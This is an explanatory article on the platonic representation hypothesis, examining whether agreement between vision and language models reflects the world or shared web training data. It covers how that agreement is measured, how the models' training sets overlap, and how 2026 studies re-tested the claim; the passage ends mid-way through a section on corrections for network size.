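# Shared web data and the platonic representation hypothesis: do vision and language models converge on reality or on the same internet?

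## The hypothesis, the shared-data objection and how agreement is measured

Neural networks are the trainable systems behind current software for recognising images and producing text. According to the platonic representation hypothesis, networks that learn from different data, with different objectives and in different modalities (kinds of data, such as images, text or audio) are converging on one statistical model of reality. Huh, Cheung and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the hypothesis in a position paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They surveyed earlier reports of similarity between networks and added a comparison of vision models with language models.

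The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only from the shadows it casts on a wall. In the hypothesis, the training data are the shadows. Huh and colleagues write Z for the world, X for images and Y for text. A camera pointed at a scene produces an image, a person describing the scene produces a sentence, and both are projections of the same Z. A network trained only on X and one trained only on Y can therefore learn the same regularities. Huh and colleagues use "statistical model of reality" to mean a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate the data, or roughly, which things happen, how often, and together with what else.

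The paper gives three reasons why scale should drive convergence. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer internal representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best available solution. Deep networks also tend towards simple fits to their data, and the paper predicts that this tendency will strengthen with size. It adds a mathematical argument based on how often events occur together.

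Three claims need to be kept apart: that models agree, that shared training data causes the agreement, and that what they agree on is reality. Evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another. Huh and colleagues separate the first claim from the third. They take the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way, from Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, and define their own hypothesis as that scenario plus the condition that the common representation reflects the underlying world. Networks could share a representation that doesn't meet this condition, for instance one that reflects what people like to upload.

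### Representation, kernel and alignment

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron. Such a list is the network's representation of the input. It is a vector in a space with one dimension per number, often thousands in total. Formally, a representation is the function *f* that assigns a vector *f*(*x*) to every input *x*.

Comparing two networks number by number makes no sense, because each develops its own coordinates in training. The seventeenth number in one network's representation of an input bears no relation to the seventeenth in another's, and the representations may differ in length. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, liken this to two maps of one city with different conventions for north. Researchers therefore compare how representations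 relate to one another within each network. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* illustrates this with animals. In most language models, "dog" will lie near "cat" and far from "jellyfish", but models may differ on whether "dog" lies nearer to "cat" or to "wolf".

The full set of such relations is the model's similarity structure, or kernel:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

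The angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. For vectors of equal length, the more nearly they point the same way, the larger the number. For *n* inputs the kernel is a table with *n* rows and *n* columns. Alignment is the degree to which two models' tables agree, in other words the degree to which they judge the same items to be similar to one another. (The word has nothing to do, in this use, with aligning AI with human goals.)

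A vision model and a text-only language model take different kinds of input, so comparing them requires captioned images. The researcher feeds each image to the vision model and its caption to the language model, so that row *i* of both tables refers to the same item. For example, Huh and colleagues explain on their project page that if the two models are aligned, the language model's similarity between the words "apple" and "orange" roughly equals the vision model's similarity between pictures of an apple and an orange.

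### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

There are many ways to condense two tables into one number. Huh and colleagues chose the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item, list the *k* items that the vision model places closest to it, do the same with the language model, and count how many names appear on both lists. Divide by *k*, then average over all *n* items:

$$m = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{\text{img}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

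$N_k(i)$ is the list of item *i*'s *k* nearest neighbours, excluding *i* itself. A score of 1 means that all the lists match, and a score of 0 means that no item's lists share a neighbour.

Take five captioned images and *k* = 2. The captions are "a dog on a lawn", "a wolf in the snow", "a cat on a sofa", "a snowplough clearing snow" and "a red bus". Suppose that the two models produce these (invented) neighbours, the nearest first:

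| Item | Vision model | Language model | In common | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 | 1 |
| wolf | dog, snowplough | dog, cat | 1 | 0.5 |
| cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 | 1 |
| snowplough | bus, wolf | bus, wolf | 2 | 1 |
| bus | snowplough, cat | snowplough, dog | 1 | 0.5 |

The shares add up to 4, which divided by 5 items gives a score of 0.8. The models disagree about the wolf, which the vision model places beside the snowplough because both pictures are mostly white. The dog's share is 1 even though the models list its two neighbours in a different order, because the score ignores order.

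A score of 0.8 means little in such a small set. Each item has only four possible neighbours, and two are selected for each model, so random selections would agree on half of them on average. The chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), or nearly *k*/*n* in a large set. Huh and colleagues used *k* = 10 and 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, which puts chance at about 0.01. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Back into Plato's Cave* that it falls to 0.00001 for the same *k* and a million items. A score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing *k* and the size of the gallery, the set of items searched for neighbours. The original procedure also compared many pairs of layers and kept the highest score, which raises the result slightly even for unrelated models.

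The usual alternative is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) recommended for comparing networks. It subtracts the averages from each model's table of similarities, then measures how well the two tables match on a scale from 0 to 1. CKA uses all pairs, while the mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are close. If the language model in the example moved the cat even further from the snowplough, the nearest-neighbour score would stay at 0.8 but the CKA value would change.

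Huh and colleagues set CKA aside after it showed only a very weak trend, even among models of a single modality. They argue that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical. This is reasonable, but it limits what a high neighbour-overlap score can establish, because two models can share neighbourhoods and still differ in their overall layout. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found a split of this kind, according to its EPFL laboratory page. After a correction for network width and depth, most of the growth of CKA with scale disappeared, but the overlap of neighbours between modalities remained.

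### The objection as a causal question

A score above chance shows that two models have some information in common, but not where they got it. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, told Quanta Magazine that models share information "because they're both shadows of the same world."

According to the shared-data objection, many of the models compared learned from overlapping scrapes of the web, so their agreement might come from common training material and common human choices about what to publish. Shared data would then be a confound, a factor that could produce the observed agreement even if the proposed cause were absent. A hypothetical experiment to test this would keep the networks the same but draw the two training sets from separate records of the world, made by people or instruments with different habits, and measure how much of the agreement score remains.

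Quanta Magazine ranks the evidence by how much the models' training data differ. Agreement between models trained on the same data is the least convincing, because the models may merely be getting better at capturing that data's quirks. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is more convincing, and agreement between models trained on different types of data is more convincing still. This last step assumes that different types of data come from different sources. On the web they often don't, because a page supplies its pictures to one training set and its text to another. *Representing Beauty* (2025), an essay on aesthetics sympathetic to the hypothesis, describes the evidence as coming from "non-overlapping modalities and datasets". That may be nearly right for the files themselves, but it overstates how separate their sources are.

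Researchers on both sides treat the matter as unsettled. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) present dataset overlap as an unexplored alternative to the explanation that common tasks make models similar. They point out that several families of language model draw on Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Shang and colleagues, who defend a version of the hypothesis, concede that completely independent training data is "unattainable" for models of today's size. They leave open how to separate the effects of shared training data from those of shared world structure.

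### Four possible causes and how to tell them apart

"Shared data" covers at least three different situations, and an experiment that rules out one may leave the others untouched.

Item overlap means that the same documents or images appear in both training sets. Two language models may both train on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower, and both will then absorb its associations, including any mistakes. An image-only model and a text-only model cannot share items, but a vision model such as CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, can overlap with a language model whose corpus contains the same captions. To measure the effect of overlap, Li and colleagues train pairs of models on datasets in which a chosen proportion α of the items is identical and the rest is unique to each model. If agreement rises with α, shared items contribute to it. Any agreement that remains at α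 = 0 has another cause. All the items still come from one collection, however, so this design cannot test how the origin of that collection affects agreement.

In source overlap, the two training sets draw on the same websites or crawls without sharing items. For example, a travel blog might have a photograph of a lighthouse on a cliff and a paragraph about the walk up to it. If the vision model trains on the photograph and the language model on the paragraph, both training sets link the lighthouse with the cliff because of one blogger's choice. The effect of source overlap could be tested by comparing two pairs of models. One pair would train on images and text from the same pages, and the other on images from one group of sites and text from a different group, with subject matter, quantity and quality held equal. Any drop in agreement from the first pair to the second would be the contribution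 of the common source.

Shared selection is harder to remove. Two training sets can have no source in common and still reflect the same human habits of what to photograph, describe and publish. For example, scanned family albums show cakes with lit candles, and private letters mention cakes when somebody has a birthday. A model trained on the albums and one trained on the letters could agree that cakes go with candles, although most cakes never have any, because both learned from what people choose to record. The LessWrong essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* extends the point to all data. Even satellite images come from instruments that people designed, at resolutions they chose, of regions that interested them, so adding datasets gives a fuller picture of the world as humans measure it. The essay also gives the defenders' reply, that convergence is a prediction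 about ever broader data, so disagreement between models trained on narrow data does not refute it.

Switching to data from different websites will not expose selection that the sites share. That requires comparing records nobody chose for their interest, such as pictures from a camera on a timer, with photographs people chose to take in the same places. Cases where the published record differs from the world also help. If both models associate cakes with candles as strongly as photo albums do, and more strongly than real kitchens would justify, their agreement reflects what people choose to record.

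According to the hypothesis, vision and language models agree because their data record the same world. Snow and bare branches go together because cold weather brings both. A timer camera in a wood would record the connection, and so would a farmer's diary written independently of any photographs. If this explanation is right, the models should still agree when the items, sources and selection habits behind their data all differ. The similarities they represent between items should also change when the world does. To test this, an experimenter could build a simulated world in which trees lose their leaves in summer, record it in pictures and in text by separate procedures, and check whether those similarities shift accordingly in both models.

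These causes can each contribute to the same score. They are also hard to separate, because the travel blog is itself a record of a real lighthouse. An experiment that removes the common source may also remove information about the world, so either loss could explain a fall in agreement unless the replacement data are equally informative.

*Representing Beauty* answers the common-data objection with findings that deep networks and the human brain have similar representational geometry. Brains don't learn from web crawls, so these findings suggest that similar representations can arise without shared items or pages. They are weak evidence against shared selection, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions that models train on.

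### Test items that were in the training data

A separate problem arises when the test items were already in the training data, which can happen even if the vision and language models' training sets have nothing in common. Huh and colleagues' test images and captions come from Wikipedia, which Li and colleagues list among the training sources of several large language models. Suppose a caption is only the name of a bridge. A language model trained on the surrounding article can place the caption among other bridges, where the vision model places the picture, even though the caption alone would not have been enough.

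Researchers could test for this effect with photographs taken and captioned after the training data was collected, and matched to the old ones in subject and caption length. A lower score on the new items would suggest that the models had already seen the old ones. An equal score would rule out that explanation, but shared training data could still account for the agreement, because two models trained on the same data can also agree about a new photograph.

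Shared architecture can also confound the comparison. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports that untrained, randomly initialised networks had more similar representations than trained ones. It attributes the convergence that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics. Shang and colleagues, who measured whether the directions between items match across models, found almost no agreement among untrained networks. The studies use different measures, so their findings need not conflict, but a comparison needs an untrained baseline on its own measure before its result can be attributed to data of any kind.

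### What the 2024 paper says about common data

In their limitations section, Huh and colleagues discuss information that only one modality can carry, fields such as robotics that do not yet show the same convergence, special-purpose systems, the dispute over measures, and the modest vision–language score, which reached 0.16 out of a possible 1. They do not list overlapping training corpora there as a limitation. The passage closest to the shared-data objection is about what they call sociological bias, in which researchers' collective preferences, such as the wish to imitate human reasoning, may push models towards human-like representations. The "hardware lottery", in which methods succeed because they suit the available chips, may do the same.

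Elsewhere, the paper cites a 2015 finding by Lenc and Vedaldi that networks trained on two different image collections were largely compatible, and calls this a level of data independence. In explaining why models converge, it also argues that as more of them train on internet-scale data, the set of solutions that fits all the data must become relatively small. The paper therefore treats data on that scale as one of the pressures that lead models towards reality, whereas critics suspect that it produces the agreement by itself.

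## Training records: what the compared models have in common

Huh and colleagues used models that others had trained for their vision–language comparison. They downloaded the language models from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and the vision models from PyTorch Image Models (TIMM), a library of image networks. Information about each model's training data therefore comes from its developer's records, which range from a complete published corpus to a sentence or two.

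The main comparison used three families of language model (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and several kinds of vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. Much of the debate still relies on the same families. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reruns the comparison on the same test pairs with 12 language models and 17 vision transformers, or 204 model pairs. Koepke and colleagues use DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA as their main pair.

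### What the language models read

Meta published the training data mixture for LLaMA, its language model of early 2023. Common Crawl supplied 67% of the text and C4, a filtered copy of Common Crawl, supplied another 15%, so about four fifths of the text came from one archive. Wikipedia, books and the code site GitHub supplied 4.5% each, scientific papers 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%.

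These shares understate Wikipedia's influence. Meta trained on the Wikipedia text about two and a half times, but on the Common Crawl text only about once. It also trained a classifier to recognise pages cited as references in Wikipedia articles, and discarded crawled pages that did not resemble them. Wikipedia's editors therefore influenced the crawled pages, the largest part of the mixture, as well as the 4.5% they wrote.

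OpenLLaMA is an attempt to reproduce LLaMA with public data. Its first version was trained on RedPajama, an open reconstruction of Meta's training mixture for LLaMA from the same kinds of sources. The two families were trained separately, but with nearly the same recipe and many of the same documents.

BLOOM is the most distinct of the three. BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained it on ROOTS, a corpus of 1.6 terabytes in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. Volunteers selected the sources for most of ROOTS by hand, but 38% came from OSCAR, another corpus built from Common Crawl. Huh and colleagues name BLOOM, whereas Koepke and colleagues list the models as BLOOMZ, a version trained further on instructions and tasks. Some of this family's difference from the others may therefore come from the later training and not the corpus.

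The training data of the 12 language models are therefore closer to two samples of written text than to twelve. This matters for the claim that stronger language models agree better with vision models, because the families differ in both strength and training data. Huh and colleagues measured strength by how well each model predicted text from OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. A model trained mostly on English web pages has an advantage on that test over one trained on 46 languages, and it may also have an advantage on English captions from Wikipedia. A trend within one family, where the data stay nearly constant as the models grow, is better evidence that scale is responsible for the improved agreement.

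### What the vision models saw

ImageNet is the oldest of the image collections. Its makers took category names from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, entered them into image search engines, and paid online workers to check the results. The full collection, ImageNet-21k, has about 14 million images in roughly 21,000 categories. Search engines then found pictures largely through file names and the words around the pictures on the page. A classifier trained on ImageNet doesn't receive those words as input, but they helped determine which pictures it was trained on, and its labels are English nouns.

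Masked autoencoders (MAE) learn without labels. Training hides most of an image, and the network fills in the missing patches. These models were trained on the smaller ImageNet subset, which has 1.28 million images according to *Scaling Language Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025). They have the least contact with text of the vision models in the comparison, though their training images still reflect ImageNet's choice of categories.

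DINOv2, Meta's image model of 2023, also learns from images alone. It needed far more of them, and Meta built LVD-142M, a set of 142 million images, in several steps:

1. Meta's researchers gathered existing collections as seeds, among them ImageNet, sets of fine-grained categories such as aircraft, and Google Landmarks.
2. They extracted image addresses from a public repository of crawled web pages, downloaded the pictures, and removed duplicates and unsafe material. About 1.2 billion images remained.
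3. An earlier image network turned every seed and every crawled picture into a vector.
4. For each seed image they retrieved the crawled pictures with the most similar vectors, or, for small seed collections, drew pictures from the matching clusters.
5. They removed near-duplicates of the test images of standard benchmarks and combined the retrieved pictures with the seeds.

No step uses captions, but the seeds determine which of the billion-odd pictures are kept, and people had already sorted the seeds by name. DINOv2 therefore has item overlap with the ImageNet models, probable source overlap with language models trained on crawled pages, and strong shared selection. It may also share a source with the test images, because the Google Landmarks photographs come from Wikimedia Commons, which also supplies images for Wikipedia articles.

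Unlike the other models, CLIP learns from pairs of images and texts. Training pulls the vector of each image towards the vector of its own text and away from the vectors of other texts. Agreement between CLIP and a language model therefore does not test whether a model trained only on images would arrive at the structure of language. Huh and colleagues mark the CLIP models separately.

The CLIP results could come from models trained on either of two quite different datasets. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, which it has never released. It collected them using half a million search terms, many of them common words in English Wikipedia. (OpenAI called this dataset WIT, for WebImageText. It is unrelated to the Wikipedia dataset of the same name, which supplied the test pairs.) LAION, a German non-profit, published an open alternative whose English part, LAION-2B,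 has about 2.3 billion pairs.

The 2024 paper names TIMM as the source of its vision models but does not specify the CLIP weight files. Hugging Face's *Model card for vit_base_patch16_clip_224.laion2b_ft_in1k* describes a TIMM model pretrained on LAION-2B. The repository page for a related model, Hugging Face's *vit_base_patch16_clip_224.laion2b_ft_in12k_in1k*, has tags for both LAION-2B and ImageNet-12k, the dataset that Huh and colleagues list for their fine-tuned CLIP models. The paper's CLIP models were probably pretrained on LAION-2B, but this is uncertain because TIMM also distributes OpenAI's weights. The origin matters for measuring overlap because outside researchers can search LAION's records but not OpenAI's.

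The same paper also compared vision models with one another, and those models had much more varied training data. Huh and colleagues used 78 networks, including small ones trained on dozens of realistic and synthetic image sets and one with random weights. The vision–language comparison kept only the 17 vision transformers, so it lost most of that variety.

### How one crawl becomes two datasets

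Common Crawl's software requests web pages and stores what the servers return, including each page's full code. For every crawl, the organisation also publishes two smaller sets of files, one with the plain text of each page and the other with metadata that lists each page's links and images.

Language corpora usually start from the plain text of web pages. For LLaMA, software removed repeated lines such as menus and cookie notices, kept the English pages, and used a small statistical language model to filter out low-quality text. Finally, a classifier selected pages that resembled those Wikipedia cites as references. The remaining text is running prose with no pictures and mostly no sign of where they had been.

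LAION's volunteers started from the metadata files. They found every image with alt text, the short description attached to an image in a web page's code, and recorded the image's address and the text. They detected the text's language, downloaded the images, and dropped very short texts and very small files. Finally, they ran OpenAI's CLIP on each pair and kept an English pair only if the similarity between the image's vector and the text's vector was at least 0.28. Of some 50 billion candidates, the project kept fewer than 6 billion in all languages.

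This last filter matters to the shared-data objection, and page counts do not capture its effect. LAION keeps only the pairs of images and text that an earlier model, itself trained on captions from the web, scored as a good match. The filter would probably remove a photograph of an empty chair with the alt text "my grandfather". Models trained on LAION therefore learn from pairs in which the text describes what is visible far more reliably than it does on the web as a whole.

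The same travel page can therefore contribute to both datasets, with its paragraphs used to train LLaMA and its photograph used to train CLIP. The documentation for LAION and RedPajama doesn't include a count of how often this happens. LAION lists the URLs of images but not of the pages that displayed them, and one image file may appear on many pages. A researcher would have to go back to the crawl itself to match the two datasets page by page.

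### Does alt text survive text extraction?

If a language model was trained on the same alt text as CLIP, the two models share individual pieces of training data as well as sources. Whether it was depends on how HTML stores alt text. A visible caption sits between tags, like ordinary text, while alt text is an attribute inside the image's tag. Browsers show alt text only when the image fails to load, and screen readers read it aloud for blind users.

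Extractors that collect only the text between tags lose alt text. JusText, a common tool for building corpora, works this way, and the plain-text files from which LLaMA's processing began are also meant to hold a page's text without its attributes. Most alt text should therefore be absent from LLaMA's corpus. But Resiliparse, a newer tool used to build several recent open corpora, has a setting to keep or drop alt text, so two corpora from the same crawl can differ in whether they include it.

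The words in alt text often get through anyway, because website templates copy them from the product name, the headline or the visible caption, all of which an extractor can keep. Koepke and colleagues sampled 20 million pairs from LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-2B, and counted repeated captions. After they removed duplicate images, the most frequent caption was "Patent Drawing", with 10,027 occurrences, followed by "Throw Pillow", with 3,246. A shop that sells throw pillows will also print those words as the page title. Patents are prominent in text corpora too, and Google's patent site is the largest single website in C4.

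Other filters work in the opposite direction. C4 kept only lines that end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, which removes many short captions even when they are visible on the page. The training data of a language model built on such text probably contains few of CLIP's captions as captions, but it includes an unknown but large number of the sentences that surrounded the same pictures. Those sentences contain more information about which things belong together than a caption like "Throw Pillow" does.

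The image-only models and the language models therefore have no training items in common, but their sources partly overlap. The table lists the overlaps for the models in the main comparison.

| Model | Learned from | Overlap with the other models |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 82% Common Crawl (including C4), 4.5% Wikipedia, books, code, papers | Item overlap with OpenLLaMA and, to a lesser degree, BLOOMZ; source overlap with CLIP and probably DINOv2 |
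| OpenLLaMA | RedPajama, a reconstruction of LLaMA's mixture | Nearly the same as LLaMA |
| BLOOMZ | ROOTS, 38% of it from Common Crawl, then instructions and tasks | Some item overlap with the other language models; weaker source overlap with the vision models |
| ImageNet-21k classifiers | About 14 million images found by search engine, with WordNet labels | Item overlap with MAE and DINOv2; shared selection with the language models; source overlap with them unmeasured |
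| MAE | 1.28 million ImageNet images, no labels | Item overlap with the classifiers and DINOv2; shared selection with the language models |
| DINOv2 | LVD-142M: crawled images similar to seed collections, plus seeds | Item overlap with the ImageNet models; probable source overlap with the language models |
| CLIP | Probably LAION-2B: image and alt-text pairs from Common Crawl | Source overlap with all three language families; item overlap where alt text repeats visible text |
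| CLIP, fine-tuned | As CLIP, then ImageNet-12k | As CLIP, plus item overlap with the ImageNet models |

Shang and colleagues describe their 44 encoders, many from these same families, as independently trained. Even where the training runs were separate, the models did not learn from independent data.

The table also shows that the shared-data objection is weakest for pairs such as an MAE model and BLOOMZ. They have no training items in common, and their sources probably overlap little, since the MAE model was trained on about a million ImageNet pictures chosen by category and BLOOMZ on a corpus that volunteers largely assembled by hand. Any agreement between them is therefore hard to attribute to shared web pages. It could still come from shared selection, because ImageNet's photographs reflect what people thought worth photographing and naming.

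### The test pairs from Wikipedia

The 1,024 captioned images come from the Wikipedia-based Image Text dataset (WIT), which Google researchers released in 2021. *Announcing WIT* (Srinivasan and Raman, 2021) presents the dataset as an alternative to paying people to write captions or harvesting alt text from the web. *WIT* (Srinivasan, Raman and Chen, 2021) reports that it has 37.6 million image–text examples with 11.5 million different images. Wikimedia's *Dataset Card for WIT* shows that the records link each image to its file on Wikimedia Commons and to the Wikipedia pages that use it.

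All three language model families were trained on Wikipedia, so their data almost certainly included the articles around the test images. It is less clear whether it included the captions. Standard tools for cleaning Wikipedia's own database files delete image links along with their captions. Common Crawl's copies of Wikipedia pages keep the captions as visible text, unless a later filter removes them.

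On the image side, Koepke and colleagues provide a rare direct measurement of overlap with the test data. They searched their sample of 20 million LAION pairs for the test items and removed the matches before using it. A fingerprinting method that tolerates recompression flagged 53 images as near-duplicates of test images, and 14 further pairs had captions identical to a test caption. The sample is a twentieth of LAION-400M. If it is representative, the whole set has roughly 1,000 such images and 300 such captions, and LAION-2B, which is several times larger, presumably has more. Most of these may be copies of a few popular pictures, so the number of distinct test items among them may be much smaller. An exact match on a caption as generic as "coat of arms" also doesn't show that anyone copied the pair.

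This exposure could raise the measured agreement in two ways. First, a language model's representation of a short caption can reflect the related article it was trained on, as in the earlier example of the bridge. Larger models memorize more of their training data, so this could also make agreement rise faster with scale. Second, CLIP may have trained on some of the test images together with their captions, in which case it would have learned directly to map those images close to their captions.

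Exposure to the test items is not enough to make a vision model and a language model agree, because the score depends on each item's neighbours and not on recognising the item. If DINOv2 was trained on a test photograph, it may represent that photograph more sharply, but it was trained on no text and has no information about which captions resemble one another. Memorising a caption word for word doesn't help a language model either. The models agree only if what each has learned about an item leads to the same neighbours. For an image-only model and a text-only model, that information has to be about the subject of the picture or about how Wikipedia's editors illustrate such subjects. The second is a real possibility, since articles on small towns across Europe tend to be illustrated with a town hall, a church and a coat of arms.

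Repeated captions are a smaller problem than they seem. In the English part of WIT, after duplicate images are removed, 5.21% of the pairs have a caption that occurs more than once. "Coat of arms" appears 2,716 times and "Town hall" 2,361. But the pool has about 2.5 million pairs, so a random sample of 1,024 should contain each of these captions about once.

Koepke and colleagues also replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions by Gemini, Google's multimodal model. These descriptions are newer than OpenLLaMA, so they cannot have been in its training data. OpenLLaMA's agreement with DINOv2 was higher with them than with the original captions, so it does not depend on familiar wording. The experiment does not measure the effect of familiarity, though, because the new descriptions also averaged 478 words and contained much more visual detail.

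### What developers disclose now

For the second part of their study, Huh and colleagues added OLMo, Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and Mixtral. Only OLMo came with its training text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes this text for its OLMo models, and did so again for OLMo 3 in late 2025. Anyone can search it for a test caption or for pages that also supplied images to LAION. Meta described the data for Llama 3 as about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) from publicly available sources. Mistral's papers give no breakdown of the training data.

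Apart from OLMo 2 and 3, most of the 36 recent language models that Koepke and colleagues tested also have open weights but closed training data. These include Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Without access to the data, researchers can't measure overlap, even roughly. They can ask a model to complete a test caption, but if it fails, the caption may still have been in its training data.

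For some recent models, even the separation between vision and language is in doubt. The larger Gemma 3 models were trained on images as well as text. Alibaba used a vision-language model to extract text from scanned documents for Qwen3, and Microsoft trained Phi-4 on data that included much text written by GPT-4o, which had learned from images. Such material can pass knowledge from images to a model trained only on text. This is less of a problem for the older models in the 2024 comparison, because most of their training text predates this practice.

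Disclosure about training images was already partial and has since decreased. Meta published the method behind LVD-142M, the training set for DINOv2, but not the images. For DINOv3, released in August 2025, Meta reports selecting 1.7 billion images from a pool of about 17 billion from public Instagram posts. Meta also lists public Instagram and Facebook posts among the training data of Llama 4, its language model of the same year. A comparison of DINOv3 with Llama 4 could therefore involve photographs and captions from the same posts, and only Meta could check. DINOv3 probably shares fewer sources with language models trained mainly on Common Crawl, to which Instagram contributes little. OLMo 3 would be a better model to compare with DINOv3, because its training data is searchable and its main sources differ from DINOv3's.

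Text can also influence a model whose training objective uses no language, if the training images were selected by their accompanying text. *Scaling Language Free Visual Representation Learning* trains image-only models of up to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion web images from MetaCLIP, a dataset that Meta built to imitate OpenAI's private one. Meta kept an image only if its alt text matched an entry in a list of terms from Wikipedia and WordNet.

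Although LAION-2B is an open dataset, someone who rebuilds it today gets a different set of images from the one that CLIP models were trained on in 2022. LAION distributes links rather than images, and many of the links no longer work. It also withdrew its datasets in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to images of child sexual abuse in them, and published a cleaned version the following year.

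Since August 2025, EU law has required developers who bring a new general-purpose model to the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, including the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites. Comparing two of these summaries can show which websites both models drew on, but not whether a photograph and a paragraph came from the same page.

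## Measurements of agreement between vision and language models

In 2024, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image-text pairs from Wikipedia to measure how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours (*k* = 10) a vision model and a language model had in common. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that the best-matched models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours per item. Two random lists would share an average of 0.1.

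The argument for convergence depended more on the trend than on the level of agreement. Language models' agreement with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well they predicted web text. Better vision models also agreed more with the language models. CLIP, which learned from captions, scored highest, and its scores dropped after fine-tuning on ImageNet categories. Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16 means strong alignment, with the remaining gap being noise, or poor alignment "with major differences left to explain".

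Several groups took it up in 2026. Their results conflict on the surface, mostly because they compare the models at different levels of detail.

### Larger galleries

A set of 1,024 assorted Wikipedia pictures may contain one photograph of a car and only a handful of other vehicles. Both models then list those vehicles among the car photograph's nearest neighbors because nothing closer is available. In a set of a million, the vision model can find cars photographed in the same pose, while the language model finds captions that name the same make, so the two lists overlap less.

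Koepke and colleagues tested how far the 2024 score depended on this lack of alternatives. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbours among a million Wikipedia pairs, then among 15 million pairs from LAION. Between the original gallery and the largest, the score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with *k* = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with *k* = 1. Even 0.008 may be too high, because most of the matches in their examples from the larger galleries were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

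The overlap of about 1% is still some 12,000 times the level expected by chance, which is about 0.0000007 for ten neighbours out of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues put the ratio at about 800, which fits a gallery of one million. They reply that the ratio does not settle the question, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail and a 1% overlap falls far short of that. This is a fair reply to the claim that models are arriving at the same representation, but it does not show that fine agreement is absent. The leftover near-duplicates could, however, account for much of the agreement that remains.

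The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased *k* with the gallery, setting it to 1% of the items (10 neighbours out of 1,024, but 150,000 out of 15 million). A list of 150,000 neighbours can only mark out a broad region, such as vehicles or churches. The 2024 score, which used 10 neighbours out of 1,024, therefore also measured broad agreement. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared a language model with a video model and an audio model, in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

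To check that large galleries don't break the measure, they also compared models of the same modality. Pairs such as OpenLLaMA's 3-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions, or DINOv2 and CLIP's image network, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the galleries of 1 million and 15 million, so the measure can evidently detect fine-grained agreement. But the two OpenLLaMA models learned from largely the same text, so their high score may reflect common training data as well as a common modality. DINOv2 and CLIP are a better control because they differ in both training data and objective, although both learned from web images.

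Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the fall in measured agreement comes at least partly from a change of scale. With *k* fixed, the neighbourhood shrinks as the gallery grows, so the test becomes stricter. They measured this on COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions, in galleries of 256 to 16,384 images. The median score of 15 vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, or by about a third with each doubling of the gallery. For pairs of vision models, the score fell by about 14% with each doubling. It barely fell for pairs of Pythia language models that differed only in their random starting point.

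This changes the interpretation less than it may seem, because Koepke and colleagues also describe a fixed *k* as an increasingly fine-grained test. Shi and colleagues are right that the drop from 0.135 to 0.008 does not mean that models agree less when there are more images. But if the models agreed equally well at all scales, a stricter test would not lower the score, and for the Pythia pairs it hardly did. The ordering of the three groups also makes it hard to attribute the differences to modality alone, since the Pythia models share architecture, objective and training text, the vision models share less, and the vision–language pairs share the least.

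One further drop in the score is weak evidence about the models. A picture can have many valid captions, and a caption can fit many pictures, but the 2024 test pairs each image with one caption. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with up to 12 generated images per text prompt and 11 generated captions per photograph. The score fell as they added versions of only the images or only the text, even when they counted any version of the right item as a match. With more images per prompt, an image's closest neighbours were other images of the same prompt, while the prompt itself had only one version. They consider this a flaw in the measure, not evidence against convergence.

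### Corrections for the size of the networks

A rising score can also be an artefact of larger networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić at EPFL identify two ways this happens.

Wider networks produce longer vectors. When vectors have thousands of entries and the test has only 1,024 items, two unrelated sets of vectors will match to some degree by chance. For CKA, this chance agreement grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the vector length and *n* is the number of items. In the 2024 comparison, this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8. The neighbour score is largely unaffected because its chance level does not depend on vector length.

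The 2024 procedure compares all pairs of layers between two networks and keeps the best match, so deeper networks involve more comparisons. Networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons, while networks with 12 and 24 layers give 288. The best match tends to be higher when there are more comparisons, even by chance alone.

The remedy is to measure the luck. The EPFL researchers shuffle the captions so that each image is paired with the wrong text, repeat the entire search over layers, and record the best score. After many shuffles they take τ, a threshold that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, and rescale the observed score *T*:

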